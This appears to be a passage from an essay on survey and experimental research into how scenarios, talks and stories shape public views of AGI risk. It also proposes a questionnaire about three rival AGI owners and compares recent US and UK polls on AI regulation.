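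In the main part of the experiment, another 718 people read neutral articles about AI. Some versions described AI systems in human terms, as thinking or deciding. The wording made little or no difference. This suggests that readers of a scenario respond more to its events than to whether it describes the AI as wanting things. However, a long story with an AI as a character might have a stronger effect than a few altered phrases.

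Live events can also change people's estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people at Harvard before and after a talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50% to 70%, but respondents chose from seven broad ranges, so the median could only move in large steps. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer.

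Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. Soares was the speaker and an author of the study, the audience knew what he believed, and there was no comparison group. The survey is good evidence of what happened in that hall, but it doesn't show whether the changes lasted or whether a critic of Soares could have persuaded the same newcomers to lower their estimates.

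*Effective AI Outreach* reports an even simpler test, in which 79% of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks after about three minutes with educational material. Participants were judging their own change of mind, and some may have given the answer they thought the researcher wanted. Asking people to rate their concern both before and after seeing the material avoids part of this problem.

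### Putting the reader in the story

*The As-If Machine* (2026) tests a more personal version of the 2019 summit's day-in-the-life exercise. With an AI's help, participants wrote stories about their own lives under a future policy. They mostly supplied the point of view and the emotions, while the AI supplied concrete details.

The subjects were science funding, with 1,007 participants, and satellite cybersecurity, with 894, rather than AGI. For comparison, other participants read an expert's short account of the same subject or wrote with the AI about something unrelated. On satellites, writing about oneself left policy support 0.54 standard deviations higher than reading the expert's account did. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average writer was more supportive than about 71% of the readers. On science funding, the difference was only 0.16 standard deviations, which puts the average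 writer above about 56% of readers, and the advantage over unrelated writing could have been due to chance.

The contrast between the subjects may be due to how much people already knew about each. Few people have an opinion about satellite security, so one story can have a large effect. AGI is probably in between, because most people have heard of powerful AI but have hardly thought about a treaty between its owners.

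A moving story may also fail to change policy opinions. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual report on climate change or an AI-generated letter from the future, written as if by a stranger or by the parent's own child. Both versions of the letter increased concern for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations to an environmental charity. If this is also true of AGI, a story about a day in 2045 could move readers deeply without changing what they want their government to do.

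The experiment closest to rival AGIs is a small pilot, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*. In it, 42 members of an online group for people interested in AI and rationality estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the US and China in the next 100 years. About half first imagined being the US president during a crisis. In this scenario, China's AI is rapidly improving itself and will soon control the country's military, and the president's advisers unanimously recommend a strike. Of those who read the scenario, 38% authorised the strike.

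| Cooperation between the US and China | Without the crisis story | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to develop new biological or chemical weapons with AI | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspection of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| Robust pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research in a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

All four estimates rose, perhaps surprisingly for a story about war. Readers may have reasoned that a frightening crisis would push the powers into a treaty, as it does in Peace Through Prophecy. But the groups were tiny. If individual estimates typically varied by about 25 points, the margin of error on each difference would be roughly 15 points, larger than any difference in the table. In a combined test of all four questions, chance alone would produce such a result 4% of the time. That justifies a larger experiment but doesn't establish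 that crisis stories encourage cooperation. The same story could also encourage aggression, since 38% of readers chose to attack.

### What distorts the answers

The people who chose to attend the Harvard talk about extinction were unlikely to be typical of the general public, or even of their own university. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 participants agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 national poll with the same wording, 70% of American voters agreed, and in a 2024 survey only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. The dates differ and AI improved in between, so self-selection may not explain the whole gap.

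Another mistake is to treat approval of a scenario as belief that it will happen. The UK survey avoided this by asking about feelings and likelihood separately. But even a clear question about approval may measure only what people think of a scenario's assumptions. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers to imagine working at a technology company whose largest model they believed to have subjective experience. With no information about safeguards, 54% supported the project and 20% opposed it. Among those who read that there were no safeguards, 22% supported it and 56% opposed it.

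Adding one fact therefore removed more than half of the support. Readers who liked a finalist's world may also have liked it mostly because the contest's rules said AGI had stayed safe. Someone could love To Light and still oppose any real attempt to build its AGI, because nobody can guarantee that a real AGI would stay safe.

The order of questions and options can also influence people. If they first say how much they would enjoy a future, they may then think it more likely. They may also favour options near the top of a list. Cave and colleagues showed the eight claims in random order, which spreads such effects evenly but doesn't remove them. Wagner's forum post instead put his four favourites first.

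Finally, imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then tended to expect the winner it had imagined. A detailed scenario makes events easier to imagine. It can also lead people to commit the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone.

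When the Future of Life Institute launched the contest, it warned that very vivid pictures of disaster could make people respond to the possibility of a bad outcome, ignore its probability, and so oppose a technology altogether. The institute wanted to add positive messages and hoped the contest would supply them. But a vivid picture of a good future can distort judgement in the same way, by making safe AGI seem more achievable than it is.

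### A questionnaire about three owners

A short questionnaire could avoid most of these problems. Earlier surveys have asked some of the right questions separately. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports on a US survey that asked how likely it was that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks within 10, 20 and 50 years. The poll described in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research methodologies* (2024) asked whether AI's effects on various parts of life would be more positive or negative by 2040. Neither kind of question measures how people feel about particular owners.

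Suppose a researcher recruits 1,000 adults who match the national population and gives them this description:

*In 2045, an American company working for the US government, a European public institution and the Chinese government each own an AGI. The three AGIs are about equally powerful. Under a treaty, each owner may inspect the others' systems.*

The description deliberately leaves out whether the AGIs are safe and whether people are happy. The researcher then asks four questions, with the first two in random order:

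| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is this situation in 2045? | 0–100% |
| How good or bad would it be for people like you? | −3 to +3 |
| How far would you trust each owner not to use its AGI to harm people in other countries? | 0–10 for each owner, in random order |
| Would you prefer this world, one with a single AGI owner, or one without AGI? | One choice, in random order |

Three invented respondents show why the answers should stay separate:

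| | Likelihood | Good or bad | Trust in American owner | Trust in European owner | Trust in Chinese owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | +2 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Ben | 70% | −2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Chloe | 40% | +1 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Two of the three readers like this future. One of them, Ana, thinks it very unlikely and strongly distrusts one of the owners. Her approval may depend on the treaty restraining China. Ben gives this future the highest likelihood of the three readers, and he dreads it. The average likelihood is 40%, which matches only Chloe's estimate. The average trust scores are 4.7 for the American owner, 6.3 for the European and 3 for the Chinese. Europe's high score is less reassuring if, as seems likely, Europe has the least chance of owning an AGI.

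The American score is ambiguous because Chloe may trust the government but not the company, or the reverse. A longer questionnaire would have a separate question about each. Respondents in China or Europe would probably also rank the owners differently, so a survey in one country can't show whether the world would accept the arrangement.

To measure the effect of imagination, the researcher could have a random half of the sample read a "day in the life" story set in this world before answering. If individual estimates of likelihood again vary by about 25 points, the difference between two groups of 500 would have a margin of error of about 3 points. Because the story gives readers no new evidence about what will happen, a rise of 8 points would be clear evidence that imagining this future had made it seem likelier. The researcher could also tell half of each group that experts disagree about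 whether the owners can control their AGIs. A large fall in approval would show how much people had been taking safety for granted.

### How recent polls compare

National polls give some idea of the views a typical reader would bring to such a questionnaire. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a survey of 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025, 49% expected AI to reach expert level within two years, and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. About three-quarters wanted strong regulation of AI development. Many Americans therefore expect very powerful AI soon without necessarily welcoming it. The institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so its choice of questions deserves some caution.

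In the same survey, two-thirds of respondents thought advanced AI was likely to cause significant harm to humanity if developers built it without proper safeguards. This is compatible with the friendly reception of some contest worlds, because the contest's readers saw worlds in which the safeguards had worked.

British polls show a similar wariness. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports King's College London research in which two-thirds of the public wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development, and one in five thought AI would lead to civil unrest. More than half supported taxing companies that replace workers with AI to pay for retraining. *More fear than hope* (Simperl, 2026) presents UK figures in which a majority would slow AI down to protect jobs, and adds that the public pays much less attention to AI than specialists do.

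Poll answers are less stable when people have paid little attention to the subject, as the large shifts among newcomers at Harvard suggest. Many people will first encounter the idea of three AGI owners in the questionnaire, and they may answer according to what they already think of America, Europe and China. Their views on regulation don't show who they want to own an AGI either. Someone who wants strict rules for AI companies may trust a government to own an AGI instead, or may distrust both and hope the rules will stop anyone from building one.
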